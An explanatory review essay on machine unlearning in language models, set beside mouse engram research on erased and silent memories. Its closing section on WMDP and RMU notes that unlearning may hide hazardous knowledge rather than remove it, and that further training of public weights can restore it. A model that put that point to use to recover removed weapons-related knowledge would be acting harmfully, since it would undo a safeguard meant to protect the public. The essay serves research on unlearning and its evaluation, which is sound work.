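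The edited network differed more from a retrained one internally. One measure is how clearly the removed class's internal vectors separate from those of other classes. This separation was 0.41 in a retrained network but 0.61 after trace removal with α = 0.6, the strength that best matched the retrained network's accuracy. That edit therefore left the class easier to detect inside the network than retraining did. With α = 1, the separation fell to 0.38, but the accuracy score also fell, to 0.930.

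CIFAR-100 also provides a test of overlap, because its classes come in groups of five related ones, such as the tree group that includes oaks and maples. Removing a class lowered accuracy on the others in its group by 0.8 percentage points on average and hardly affected classes outside it. Within a group, the drop in accuracy rose smoothly with the cosine between the classes' average inputs.

A layer with hundreds of neurons has plenty of room for a hundred classes. A language model has to distinguish far more facts than it has neurons in a layer, so crowding should be a bigger problem.

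### Twenty authors who never existed

Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. Researchers fine-tune a model on all of them and then try to make it forget some. Because the invented authors appear nowhere else, researchers can also train a comparison model on data that leaves out the ones to be forgotten. Kwon and colleagues removed 20 authors from Llama-3.2-1B, which has about 1.2 billion weights.

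They tested two versions, one that uses the same strength (α = 0.6) in every matrix and one that edits a matrix more strongly if its trace is large relative to its weights. The table compares these with NPO and AltPO, two methods that gradually train the model away from the unwanted answers, and with UCE, an older method that also uses a formula.

| Method | Exact memorization (lower is better) | Utility | Privacy | Overall |
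|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.004 | 0.000 |
| Trace removal, uniform strength | 0.007 | 0.880 | 0.483 | 0.698 |
| Trace removal, adaptive strength | 0.028 | 0.926 | 0.645 | 0.818 |
| UCE | 0.135 | 0.951 | 0.418 | 0.659 |
| NPO | 0.095 | 0.950 | 0.948 | 0.944 |
| AltPO | 0.095 | 0.986 | 0.955 | 0.955 |

Exact memorization is the share of an answer's tokens that the model reproduces, rescaled so that 0 matches the comparison model and 1 matches the model before unlearning. Utility measures the model's remaining knowledge of other subjects and its fluency. The privacy score is based on attacks for detecting whether a text was in the training data, and it reaches 1 when they perform equally well on the edited model and the comparison model.

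Trace removal works well for knowledge that is supposedly spread throughout the network. It left less exact memorization than any of the eight methods that use further training, the best of which left 0.095. It took about two minutes, while those methods take tens of minutes to an hour.

The advantage did not extend to reworded answers. On a similar scale for the probability of a paraphrased correct answer, adaptive trace removal left 0.084, compared with 0.010 for AltPO. The low privacy score also suggests that the edited model behaves differently from one never trained on the authors. Such a model would still respond normally to an unfamiliar name in an ordinary English question, whereas the formula pushes each layer's response to those questions toward zero. An unnaturally weak response could reveal which authors were forgotten. In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025)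 found that methods lost privacy when they forgot either too little or too much.

Kwon and colleagues ran their comparison in Dorna and colleagues' framework, where the rankings depend heavily on tuning. When Dorna and colleagues tuned each method only for memorization and utility, AltPO's privacy score on TOFU was 0.06, not 0.955. They also found that exact memorization was good at separating models that had seen the authors from models that had not (0.90, where guessing gives 0.5). It was less reliable in relearning tests, in which many unlearned models regained the answers faster than a model that had never seen them. A score of 0.028 therefore does not prove that the knowledge is gone, and a relearning test on the edited model would be more informative.

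### Facts added late

Everything in TOFU entered the model through fine-tuning on isolated facts. Facts from the original training may be harder to remove. In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds in models that process both pictures and text. They paired real faces with invented people and real landmarks with invented ones, and fine-tuned the models on the invented ones. When they applied NPO with identical settings, the fine-tuned knowledge collapsed within the first pass through the data, while knowledge from the original training faded much more slowly.

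Chew and colleagues also give a theoretical reason. Fine-tuned knowledge can in principle be removed at no cost to anything else, by going back to the weights from before fine-tuning. Knowledge from the original training has no such earlier version of the model to return to. If s is the model's score on the target and forgetting requires lowering it by γ, they prove that the loss on other knowledge is at least

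μγ²/(2K²) − ε₀γ/K

where μ, K and ε₀ are constants that depend on the model. Under their assumptions this is greater than zero, and for large γ it grows roughly with the square of the required forgetting. The proof assumes that the target and the other knowledge are connected in the model, so it makes the entanglement precise but does not establish how much of it there is.

Trace removal does more than reverse the fine-tuning. When Kwon and colleagues applied the formula to only the weight changes from fine-tuning, exact memorization rose from 0.028 to 0.617. They attribute this to each layer's edit changing the next layer's inputs, which the simple formula does not account for when the aim is to restore earlier responses. With W₀ set to zero, the aim is no response, and each layer can be solved separately.

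This success makes the word "engram" harder to justify, because W⁺ is the part of the trained weights that responds to the target, including whatever was there before the model learned the fact. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge this and say their method identifies a functional component rather than reconstructing what learning changed.

### Query, key and gate weights

The trace extends through all 16 layers of Llama-3.2-1B, but not evenly. Relative to the weights, it is largest in the query and key matrices, which determine which earlier tokens an attention head reads from, and in the gate matrices, which help set how active each MLP neuron becomes. Kwon and colleagues then edited only some of the matrices.

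| Matrices edited | Exact memorization | Utility | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.028 | 0.926 | 0.819 |
| Query, key and gate | 0.076 | 0.928 | 0.819 |
| Query and key | 0.554 | 0.590 | 0.510 |
| All except query, key and gate | 0.505 | 0.968 | 0.238 |

Kwon and colleagues conclude that the memory resides in the query, key and gate matrices. The last row only partly supports this, because editing the other matrices still removed about half of the exact memorization. The overall score in that row is so low mainly because it is a harmonic mean that includes a privacy score of 0.099. The first row's scores also match those of the adaptive version, which edits matrices with small traces more gently, so the other matrices may have contributed less partly because the method changed them less.

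For GPT-2 XL, causal tracing instead identified the outputs of middle MLP layers, and ROME edits the matrix that produces them. The two results need not conflict, since they come from different models and different facts. They may also concern different parts of recall. Query, key and gate weights control what the model looks up, while the matrix that ROME edits supplies the content. An edit that disrupts the lookup could stop the model from giving the answers while leaving much of their content in the other matrices. This would be expected if an entity cell only provides access to facts stored elsewhere.

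### Removing one trace after another

If traces simply add, an operator could extract them all once and then subtract any combination. Kwon and colleagues hypothesize that such combinations reach the same state regardless of the order of learning. In *Forgetting Is Not a Fix*, Schessl (2026) tested this on three models with 0.5 to 1.1 billion weights, using Kwon's software and six facts, such as which cities the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre are in.

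Schessl compared extracting every trace from the original model with extracting each trace from the model as the previous edit had left it. The two sets of final weights differed by 61–71% of the total size of the edit. Each edit changes the activations that later layers receive, so Σ⁺ and Σ⁻ have changed by the time the operator calculates the next trace.

With fresh extraction, the order of the edits also mattered, especially for related facts. In one model, Schessl erased facts about the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre in both orders. The probability of the Colosseum's location, which Schessl had not edited, was about 43% per token of the answer after one order and about 0.15% after the other.

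Erased facts also partly returned. In the smallest model, the probability of the correct answer about the Eiffel Tower fell from 95% to about 0.01%, then rose to 0.8% after two edits to other facts. That is a large relative increase, but the answer was still very unlikely. Schessl estimated the traces from a few dozen sentences, so the damage to other facts may be worse than it would be with a larger reference set. The experiment does not contradict the results for single edits, but it does mean that each deletion needs to be checked again after later ones.

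### Choosing the coordinates

In the first two-neuron example, the trace generally changes every weight in the matrix, yet describing how it responds to the input takes only one pattern, (1, −0.75), the fewest possible. Similarly, Nanda's clock arithmetic was compact only when described in wave frequencies.

Kwon and colleagues in effect use labeled examples to choose new coordinates of this kind for each target. Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each activation as a sum of a few learned directions, are meant to find one set of coordinates for all concepts, without anyone naming them beforehand. If the directions matched the features the model uses, removing a fact could be as simple as deleting its direction.

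Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this with artificial activations whose true features they knew. They placed 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 present at a time and some much more frequent than others. All four kinds of autoencoder reproduced 71% of the variation in the activations, but three found only 7–9% of the true features, and the fourth found 43%. They mostly found the most frequent features. A fact about a minor politician comes up rarely, so an autoencoder would probably miss its direction.

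Nobody knows the true features of real language models, so Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained autoencoders with restricted ones. In the restricted version that most closely matched the fully trained ones, each direction started at random and had to stay near its starting point. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for how well a short description predicts when a direction is active, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting a concept from one direction, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. An edit might make the model place Paris in Japan while still associating it with the French language.

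The restricted autoencoders could still learn a great deal, even though each direction had to stay near its random starting point. Each direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its start, which allows it to turn by up to 37 degrees. After turning that far, it can have a cosine of 0.6 with a feature that was originally at right angles to it. By comparison, two random directions in the model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. Learning the directions therefore helps, but a good score on these tests is weak evidence that the model itself uses those directions.

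Directions learned for a particular purpose have done better. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, compared ways to locate causal variables, the intermediate quantities that a model computes on the way to an answer. Features from sparse autoencoders were generally no better than the individual entries of the activation vector. The best method was distributed alignment search, in which the researcher specifies a variable and the method searches for directions that change the answer as predicted when their values are swapped between two prompts. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reported further gains from low-dimensional and nonlinear projections in a later competition on the same benchmark.

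A search tailored to one fact can also succeed too easily, because the difference between any two activation vectors lies along a single direction. A researcher who may choose any direction can therefore always find one that separates a given pair of prompts. The direction is informative when it also works on new wordings and doesn't affect related facts. The same test applies to trace removal, and its examples must cover both the knowledge to be removed and whatever the operator wants to keep. In the two-neuron example, the edit shifted the response to the input (0, 1) by 75% of the target's original response when that input was missing from the references.

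## Erased memories and unreachable memories in mice

Kwon and colleagues needed every weight of a trained model to calculate a trace and subtract it. Nobody has such a record of a mouse's synapses, but biologists can influence in advance which neurons will store a memory, and then kill those neurons. After this procedure, mice lose the memory. In other experiments, mice appeared to have lost a memory until researchers brought it back by shining light on a small group of tagged cells.

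### Extra CREB in random neurons

Memory allocation is the process that determines which neurons take up a new memory. Biologists have often studied it with tone fear conditioning, in which a mouse hears a tone with a foot shock and afterwards freezes when it hears the tone. This memory depends on the lateral amygdala. *CREB and neuronal selection for memory trace* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2013) cites estimates that about 70% of the neurons there receive sensory signals during training, but only about a quarter show the synaptic changes that accompany learning. More neurons could therefore take up the memory than actually do.

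Han, Kushner and colleagues (2007) tested whether the protein CREB, which switches on other genes, influences the selection. They injected the lateral amygdala with a virus that delivered extra copies of the CREB gene to a random 10–20% of its neurons. To see which neurons were active during training or recall, they looked for RNA from the gene Arc. This RNA stays in a neuron's nucleus for only a few minutes after the neuron fires.

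Neurons with extra CREB were about three times as likely as their neighbors to be active in normal mice, and about ten times as likely in mice bred to have very little CREB. Neurons given a defective version of CREB were about one-twelfth as likely as their neighbors to be active. The low-CREB mice normally learn this task poorly, but extra CREB in a small minority of amygdala neurons raised their freezing to the normal level.

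CREB switches on genes, so it might have switched on Arc directly. Han and colleagues ruled this out by showing that raising CREB in untrained mice left Arc at its usual level. *Catching the engram* notes that the total number of active neurons stayed the same, so the neurons with extra CREB replaced others that would have been active. Biologists therefore describe allocation as a competition.

### Competition by excitability

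Neurons differ in excitability, which is how readily a given input makes them fire. Kim and colleagues describe recordings by Zhou and colleagues in which extra CREB lowered the threshold at which amygdala neurons fired, without changing their resting voltage. When the tone and the shock arrive, a more excitable neuron is more likely to fire, and by Hebb's rule its active inputs then strengthen. Neurons that fire can also excite inhibitory cells, which make neighboring neurons less likely to fire.

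If excitability determines which neurons take up a memory, extra CREB should be unnecessary. Guskjolen and Cembrowski cite experiments that support this. Raising the excitability of some neurons without changing their CREB made them more likely to take up a memory, while suppressing the excitability of neurons with extra CREB removed their advantage. Rogerson, Jayaprakash and colleagues (2016), in *Molecular and Cellular Mechanisms for Trapping and Activating Emotional Memories*, also used light to show that both CREB and excitability influence which neurons in the amygdala take up a memory.

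CREB may also act in other ways. It affects how synapses change, and Sargin, Mercaldo and colleagues (2013), in *CREB regulates spine density of lateral amygdala neurons*, investigated whether it favors a neuron by changing the number of its dendritic spines. It is also uncertain how much CREB matters in an ordinary mouse. Guskjolen and Cembrowski report that natural fluctuations in excitability influence which neurons take up a memory. They add that nobody has shown this for natural fluctuations in CREB, which may be too slow to have that effect.

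Where in the amygdala a memory is stored therefore depends partly on which neurons are excitable during training. Two mice with the same training would store the same fear in different cells, and a single mouse might have stored it in different cells if trained on another day.

### Two events within six hours

Learning temporarily makes the neurons involved more excitable. If a second event follows soon, those neurons are more likely to be recruited again, so the two memories will share cells.

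Rashid and colleagues (2016), in *Competition between engrams influences fear memory formation and recall*, tested this by giving mice two different fear conditioning sessions at various intervals while using light to change the excitability of amygdala neurons. AAAS's *Temporal Context and Emotional Memory*, a conference summary of this work, reports that the same neurons store both memories if the sessions are within six hours of each other, and separate groups store them if the interval is longer. A review, *How Fear Memory is Updated*, adds that inhibitory cells called parvalbumin interneurons regulate the competition between engrams.

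Cai, Aharoni and colleagues (2016), in *A shared neural ensemble links distinct contextual memories encoded close in time*, found a similar effect in CA1. When mice explored two boxes within a day, the groups of active cells overlapped more than when the visits were a week apart. The overlap also affected behavior. According to *Human Memories Can Be Linked by Temporal Proximity*, neither box was frightening at first, but when the mice received a shock in one of them several days later, their fear transferred to the other.

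A later study, *Compartmentalized dendritic plasticity in the mouse retrosplenial cortex links contextual memories*, found that the retrosplenial cells active in two boxes overlapped more when mice explored the boxes five hours apart than when they explored them seven days apart. But the cells active in a single box also changed considerably over seven days. This drift must account for some of the difference in overlap, and it would reduce overlap even if allocation did not depend on excitability. The transfer of fear is harder to explain by drift alone, and Rashid's experiment manipulated excitability directly.

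The shared cells make it harder to remove one memory without harming others. Destroying its cells should damage other memories from the same few hours more than memories from the week before, even if the events had nothing else in common.

### Killing the neurons with extra CREB

High-CREB neurons were more likely to be active during recall, but this did not show that the memory needed them. *Selective erasure of a fear memory* (Han and colleagues, 2009) tested whether it did by killing those neurons. Mouse cells normally lack a working receptor for diphtheria toxin, so the researchers used mice with an inactive gene for the monkey version of the receptor. Their virus carried extra CREB and an enzyme that switched on the receptor gene. When they later injected the toxin, it killed only the neurons the virus had entered.

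Mice that lost their high-CREB neurons after training froze very little at the tone. Other mice, given a virus with the enzyme but no extra CREB, lost a similar number of random amygdala neurons and froze as much as before. Kim and colleagues, from Han's laboratory, list several other controls.

| Neurons killed | When they died | Fear of the tone |
|---|---|---|
| Those with extra CREB | After training | Low 2, 5 and 12 days after the toxin |
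| A similar number of random neurons | After training | Normal |
| Random neurons, with extra CREB in the surrounding area | After training | Normal |
| Those with extra CREB | Before training | Mice learned normally |
| Those that received extra CREB only after training | After training | Normal |

The third row rules out the possibility that extra CREB makes the whole amygdala so fragile that any small loss would disrupt a memory. The fourth shows that the amygdala can form a new fear memory without the high-CREB neurons. In the fifth, the memory formed before the mice received the virus, so those neurons had no special role in it, and killing them did not impair it.

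Diphtheria toxin kills cells by blocking protein production, which raised another possible explanation for the memory loss. Recalling a memory can make it temporarily unstable again, and the brain then needs new protein to restabilize it, a process called reconsolidation. In the first experiments, the mice received the toxin soon after a memory test, so it might have disrupted reconsolidation. Han's team therefore repeated the procedure without the test, giving the toxin while the mice were in their home cages, and the memory still disappeared.

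After the researchers trained the mice again, the mice froze as much as those that had lost random neurons, so the amygdala still worked and the mice could still hear the tone and freeze. But relearning is weak evidence about whether some of the old memory was left. A single pairing of tone and shock can produce a lasting fear, which leaves hardly any room for savings, the faster relearning that a leftover memory would allow. Thompson's blinking task leaves more room because it takes many trials to learn.

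By a rough calculation, Han's team may have destroyed about a third of the trace. Suppose 15% of amygdala neurons have extra CREB and each is three times as likely as its neighbors to be active. Killing those neurons would remove 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.85), or about 35%, of the active cells, while killing a random 15% of neurons would remove only about 15%. The mice lost the memory when the team killed the neurons with extra CREB, but kept it when the team killed a similar number at random.

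Memory loss may not be proportional to the number of cells lost. A mouse may freeze only if enough of the cells remain. The neurons with extra CREB may also have stored more than their share of the memory, since CREB affects synapses as well as excitability. A neuron can be active during recall without storing anything, so the count of active cells may overstate the size of the trace. The memory was still distributed over many neurons, but its loss depended on which neurons died as well as how many.

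"Erasure" fairly describes what happened to the amygdala's part of the memory. The memory may also have had parts in other regions, as Roy and colleagues found for fear of a box. If so, some record of the tone or the shock could have survived there without being able to produce freezing. Twelve days without recovery make a temporary disturbance less likely, but they do not rule out a permanent loss of access.

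The same neurons may not remain necessary, either. In *Excitability-Independent Memory Allocation for Repeated Event*, mice received the same tone fear training twice, a day apart. After the second session, the memory no longer depended on the amygdala cells that had first encoded it. Killing those cells at that point would presumably have left the fear intact.

### Silencing instead of killing

Zhou and colleagues gave amygdala neurons extra CREB and a fruit-fly receptor that dampens firing when the peptide allatostatin is present. The mice recalled their fear of the tone poorly while the peptide was acting. *The first two decades of CREB-memory research* reports that they recalled it normally in tests without the peptide.

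During the peptide test, a mouse from this experiment would have behaved much like a mouse from Han's. Both would hardly have frozen at the tone, although only the first still had the neurons that supported the memory. Poor recall doesn't show whether the trace was destroyed or became inaccessible, in a mouse or in a language model after unlearning. It may not even show that the animal ever formed a lasting memory. *Synaptic Ensemble Underlying the Selection and Consolidation of Neuronal Circuits during Learning* points out that a low score on a later test can come from a failure of encoding, consolidation or recall.

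If further tests recover the memory even once, some of the trace survived, but a failed recovery may only mean that the experimenter used the wrong cue, stimulated the wrong cells or did not wait long enough.

### Amnesia that light could reverse

Anisomycin, a drug that stops cells from making proteins, causes amnesia when mice receive it soon after training. The usual explanation was that the memory never became stable, because lasting changes in synapses require new protein. In 2015, Tomás Ryan and colleagues tested this explanation by combining anisomycin with the tagging method that Liu and colleagues had used in the dentate gyrus.

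Their mice received shocks in a box, followed immediately by anisomycin or salt water. A day later, the anisomycin mice froze much less in that box than the controls. The next day, the researchers put both groups in a different box and shone light on the dentate cells tagged during training. Both groups froze about equally. The day after that, back in the original box, the anisomycin mice still showed amnesia. The light had produced recall while it was on, but it had not restored natural recall.

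The drug had changed the tagged cells. In control mice, these cells had stronger synapses with their inputs from the cortex and more dendritic spines than untagged cells did. Anisomycin removed both differences. Tagged dentate cells were also more likely to connect with tagged cells in CA3, the next region, than with untagged ones, but this was as true after anisomycin as after salt water.

Light on the tagged cells did not cause freezing in mice that had visited the box without receiving shocks. Josselyn and Tonegawa note that it also failed when the researchers had prevented learning by silencing CA1 during training. The light's effect in the anisomycin mice therefore depended on what they had learned. The result also extended to another behavior and another brain region. The amnesic mice avoided the part of a chamber where the light came on, and light on tagged amygdala cells restored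 a lost fear of a tone.

Josselyn and Tonegawa use the term "silent engram" for a memory trace that direct stimulation can still activate but natural cues no longer can. They suggest that an engram can switch between silent and active states, and that silencing may contribute to ordinary changes in memory over time.

### Forgotten infancy

Adult humans remember almost nothing from early childhood, and young mice forget in a similar way. In *Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development* (2023), Power, Stewart and colleagues gave shocks to 17-day-old mice and adult mice in a box. Both groups feared the box a day later. After eight days the adults still did, but the young mice froze no more than mice that had never received a shock.

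In other 17-day-old mice, the researchers tagged the cells that were active during training, then waited until the mice were 63 days old. Shining light on the tagged cells in the dentate gyrus then made the mice freeze in an unfamiliar box. The light did not make mice freeze if they had been in the training box without being shocked, although a similar number of their cells were tagged. Colón and colleagues cite an earlier study in which Guskjolen's team also used light on dentate cells to recover forgotten infant memories in adult mice.

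Power and colleagues then restored natural recall by applying Ramirez's false-memory procedure to a forgotten place. They tagged the cells active in a harmless box during infancy, then reactivated those cells with light while shocking the mice as adults. These mice later froze more in the infant box than mice that had been shocked without light. This final test used no light, so the sights and smells of the box must have triggered the freezing.

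Without this treatment, returning grown mice to their infant box reactivated the tagged dentate cells no more than chance would predict. After the treatment, the box reactivated them again. The light contained no information about what the box looked like, so the mice must have kept some of that information themselves. However, the fear was new, and fear in the right box does not show that every detail of the infant memory had survived.

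When Power and colleagues activated the immune systems of pregnant mice, the male offspring still remembered the shocks eight and fifteen days later, but the females forgot as usual. These males had more tagged dentate cells than ordinary mice, and the cells had more and larger spines. The extra spines might help natural cues reach the trace, or they might be part of a stronger trace.

### Six minutes with two objects

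In *A short-term memory trace persists for days in the mouse hippocampus*, Wally, Nomoto and colleagues (2022) let mice explore two objects and later moved one of them. A mouse that remembers the old arrangement can tell which object moved and spends more time with it.

After 15 minutes of exploration, the mice still remembered the arrangement a day later, but after six minutes, they remembered it half an hour later and not the next day. Wally and colleagues tagged the cells in CA3 that were active during the six-minute exploration. A day later, they shone light on those cells' connections to CA1 while the mice explored, and the mice preferred the moved object. The light did not produce this preference when the tagged cells came from an unrelated event.

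This is better evidence of recall than freezing is. The light fell on the same connections whichever object the mouse was exploring, so it gave no information about which one had moved. To prefer the moved object, the mouse had to compare the current arrangement with some record of the old one.

The trace also made later learning easier. Mice that had a second six-minute session one or three days after the first remembered the arrangement the next day, although one such session alone was never enough. A second session after six days didn't have this effect. By then the trace may have disappeared or become too weak to help. Wally and colleagues tried light only one day after the first session, so their results don't show which happened.

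Anisomycin complicates the comparison with Ryan's experiment. When Wally and colleagues injected it into CA1 after the first session, the second session a day later no longer led to lasting memory. They concluded that even a short-term memory needs new protein for its trace to last for days. A trace survived the same drug in Ryan's mice, but Ryan's team tested for it with light, while Wally and colleagues used a second session. The drug could have left a trace in Wally's mice that light would have revealed but that could not support further learning. Shining light on the tagged cells of mice given anisomycin after the six-minute session would test this.

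### What the light might supply

Ryan's team concluded that a memory's information lies in the pattern of connections among engram cells. On this view, stronger synapses make it easier for natural cues to activate those cells, but the information survives if the synapses lose that extra strength. *Where is the engram* suggests that in many cases of amnesia from Alzheimer's disease, stroke and brain injury, the memories are also still stored but can't be retrieved, and that new treatments might restore access to them. This goes well beyond the mouse results, since both Alzheimer's disease and stroke can kill neurons, and no treatment can restore access to a memory whose engram cells are dead.

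The more usual view is that learning is stored in the strength of synapses, and Guskjolen and Cembrowski write that memories may be lost if synapses do not strengthen. They cite Ryan's result as a possible exception. But the result might still fit the usual view, because the light may make up for what the drug destroyed.

For example, suppose an amygdala cell fires when its total input reaches 10, and it receives connections from 20 tagged dentate cells. Natural recall activates only a fraction of the tagged cells, while light activates all of them.

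| Situation | Dentate cells firing | Strength of each connection | Total input | Amygdala cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural recall, no drug | 6 | 2 | 12 | Fires |
| Natural recall after anisomycin | 6 | 1 | 6 | Does not fire |
| Light after anisomycin | 20 | 1 | 20 | Fires |

In this example, the drug has partly destroyed the trace by halving the strength of every connection. Light still produces recall because it activates more cells than a natural cue does. The mouse would seem to have an intact memory that it could not reach, but the memory would be damaged. Anisomycin may well have left a damaged trace like this, because during natural recall the drugged mice still reactivated tagged cells in CA3 and the amygdala more often than chance.

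The tag also supplies a record, made by the experimenters, of which cells were active during training. Light would still activate those dentate cells if the brain had lost every means of finding them, because they carry the light-sensitive protein. Recall by light alone therefore does not show that the brain has kept its own route to the cells. The infant mice provide better evidence of such a route, since their old box could reactivate the tagged cells after the new training, with the light off.

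The surviving connections between tagged cells may instead have existed before training. Guskjolen and Cembrowski note that connections from before learning probably help determine which neurons become part of a memory, and that raising CREB in one region promotes the recruitment of connected neurons in others. Existing connections might therefore have led the tagged dentate and CA3 cells to become active together. If so, that would explain why anisomycin spared those connections, and they would not by themselves store a memory of what happened in the box. Measuring the same connections before and after training could test this, but Ryan's team measured them only afterwards, in brain slices.

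Pre-existing connections cannot fully explain the freezing, because light caused it only in mice that had learned about the shock. Something about the shock must have survived the drug, either as new connections or as synapses that remained slightly stronger. Testing with weaker light could help show how much survived. If anisomycin only keeps natural cues from reaching the memory, activating a random third of the tagged dentate cells should cause as much freezing in amnesic mice as in controls. If the drug has also weakened the connections beyond the dentate gyrus, amnesic mice should need more cells activated before they freeze.

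## Removing hazardous knowledge from a trained model

Different views of how a language model stores facts lead to different predictions about what happens when someone tries to remove them. A model might store a fact in a few weights (a localized store) or spread it across many (a distributed trace). It might also spread the fact across many weights but access it through only a few (localized access to distributed content), and entity cells may provide this kind of access.

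| | Localized store | Distributed trace | Localized access to distributed content |
|---|---|---|---|
| How few weights suffice | A few | Many, across several layers | A few to block the usual questions, many to remove the content |
| Damage to related knowledge | Little | Substantial, and greatest where traces overlap most | Little from blocking access |
| Effect of rewording the question | The fact stays gone | The fact is about equally weak under every wording | The fact returns if the new wording bypasses the blocked route |
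| Speed of relearning | As slow as learning from scratch | Fast unless the removal was nearly complete, and some facts restore others | Fast, because only the access needs repair |

Fast relearning would count against a single localized store but would not distinguish between the other two views. Rewording the question is more useful for telling them apart. Redundancy complicates the comparison, because several compact copies of a fact can look like one spread-out trace.

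### Retraining on one item restores another

The prediction that relearning some facts restores others dates from the 1980s. In *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, Hinton and Plaut (1987) trained a small network on 100 random pairs of inputs and outputs, then damaged its memory of them by training it on five new pairs. When they retrained it on 50 of the old pairs, the other 50 at first improved almost as much. Retraining on only ten pairs had a similar effect on the other 90, even though the pairs were random and the ten therefore contained no information about the 90.

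Hinton and Plaut explained that the memory of each pair was spread over many connections that also served other pairs, so retraining on some pairs pushed all the weights back toward their old values. In a simple example with two weights, the network's output is the first weight times the first input plus the second weight times the second input, and the correct output for both items is 1.

| Network | Weights | Output for (1, 0) | Output for (0.6, 0.8) |
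|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on both items | (1, 0.5) | 1 | 1 |
| After damage of (−1, 0) | (0, 0.5) | 0 | 0.4 |
| Damaged, then retrained on (1, 0) alone | (1, 0.5) | 1 | 1 |
| Blank, then trained on (1, 0) alone | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.6 |

Training on (1, 0) can change only the first weight, because the second input is zero. This raises the output for the second item by 0.6 in both the damaged network and the blank one. The damaged network still has its second weight, which supplies the remaining 0.4, so it recovers the second item fully without being retrained on it.

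This would happen even if the two items had different answers. Suppose the correct output for (0.6, 0.8) were −1 instead. The trained weights would be (1, −2), and the same damage would change the second item's output to −1.6. Retraining on the first item would bring that output back to exactly −1. A blank network trained on the first item would again give 0.6 for the second, which is further from −1 than the 0 it started with.

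However, this benefit depends on the direction of the damage. If damage of (−1, 1) had changed the original weights to (0, 1.5), the second output would have been 1.2, and retraining on the first item would have pushed it up to 1.8. When the direction of damage is chosen at random, a small amount of retraining on one of two inputs at this angle improves the output for the other about 70% of the time and worsens it the rest of the time. The benefit is therefore a tendency, and it depends on the damage being random.

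With many items, the tendency becomes much more reliable. Hinton and Plaut calculated that if each input number is 0 or 1 with equal probability, retraining on one item should at first improve another by an average of 25% as much as direct retraining would. When someone retrains on m items at once, these contributions add up. The improvement in the other items, as a share of the improvement in the retrained ones, is

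0.25m / (1 + 0.25(m − 1))

The formula gives 94% for 50 items and 77% for 10. It describes the start of retraining in a network without hidden layers. The effect shrinks as retraining continues, and it is absent between items whose inputs are at right angles. The cosine between two facts' keys also determines how far a ROME edit to one fact shifts the other, so the overlap that causes collateral damage also helps lost facts return.

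These averages do not apply directly to unlearning, because the damage from an unlearning method is targeted rather than random. But the experiment suggests a test. Researchers can remove a set of unrelated facts from a model, retrain it on half of them and check the other half. If those facts return too, the model must have kept some information about them. The test needs a control for the possibility that retraining only restores the model's tendency to answer that type of question.

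### WMDP and RMU

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan et al., 2024) gave researchers a common test for the removal of hazardous knowledge. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, and its 4,157 multiple-choice questions cover biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. The benchmark uses proxy questions because publishing truly dangerous ones would help attackers. Experts wrote questions about knowledge that leads up to the dangerous material, is closely related to it or forms one component of it, and removed anything sensitive.

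The same paper introduced an unlearning method called RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which trains the model on hazardous and ordinary text at the same time. Let M(t) be the vector that a chosen layer produces for token t, and M₀(t) the vector that the original model produces there. RMU adjusts the weights to make two quantities small:

- On hazardous text, |M(t) − cu|², where u is a fixed random direction and c is a number that sets the vector's length.
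- On ordinary text, |M(t) − M₀(t)|², multiplied by a constant that sets how much preserving other knowledge matters.

The model's internal state therefore becomes meaningless when it reads about a hazardous topic and stays nearly the same otherwise. RMU changes only the chosen layer and the two before it. Li and colleagues applied it to biology and cybersecurity but not to chemistry, where they were less sure that the benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after RMU. Guessing would give 25%, and the MMLU score shows how much general knowledge the model kept.

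| Model | Biology questions | Cybersecurity questions | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

RMU removed almost nine tenths of Yi-34B's above-chance score on the biology questions, while lowering its MMLU score by two points. It also lowered the model's score on 122 more sensitive questions that the researchers had withheld from publication. Li and colleagues then trained simple decoders to read the right answer from the unlearned model's internal activations, and these did only slightly better than guessing at every layer.

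Changes to three layers removed most of the measured knowledge, but this is weaker evidence for a localized store than the small drop in MMLU suggests. MMLU averages over many subjects, most of them unrelated to weapons. Zephyr-7B's accuracy fell greatly in virology and computer security, the subjects closest to the target, while it held up in college biology and college computer science.

Better examples of what the model should keep might have reduced the damage. Li and colleagues had collected harmless texts on biology and cybersecurity for this purpose, but RMU worked better with general Wikipedia text, because the related texts tended to teach the model the hazardous knowledge again. We would expect this if facts were stored as overlapping distributed traces, since protecting a related subject would then strengthen some of the weights that the operator is trying to weaken. It could also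 have happened because the harmless and hazardous texts contained some of the same facts.

RMU edits only a few layers, which is further evidence against complete removal. Li and colleagues acknowledged that it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". If recalling a fact normally takes several layers, scrambling the vector in one of them can block recall while the knowledge in later layers stays intact. The decoders' failure is consistent with this, because they read activations, and a scrambled activation carries little information about unedited weights. Such a model would resemble a mouse with a silent engram, a memory that natural cues can no longer retrieve.

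Li and colleagues designed RMU for a company that keeps its model's weights private and can apply unlearning just before making the model available. They did not design it to withstand further training. If the weights are public, anyone can train the model further, which often restores suppressed knowledge. Researchers have found this with many unlearning methods, sometimes after a small amount of training.

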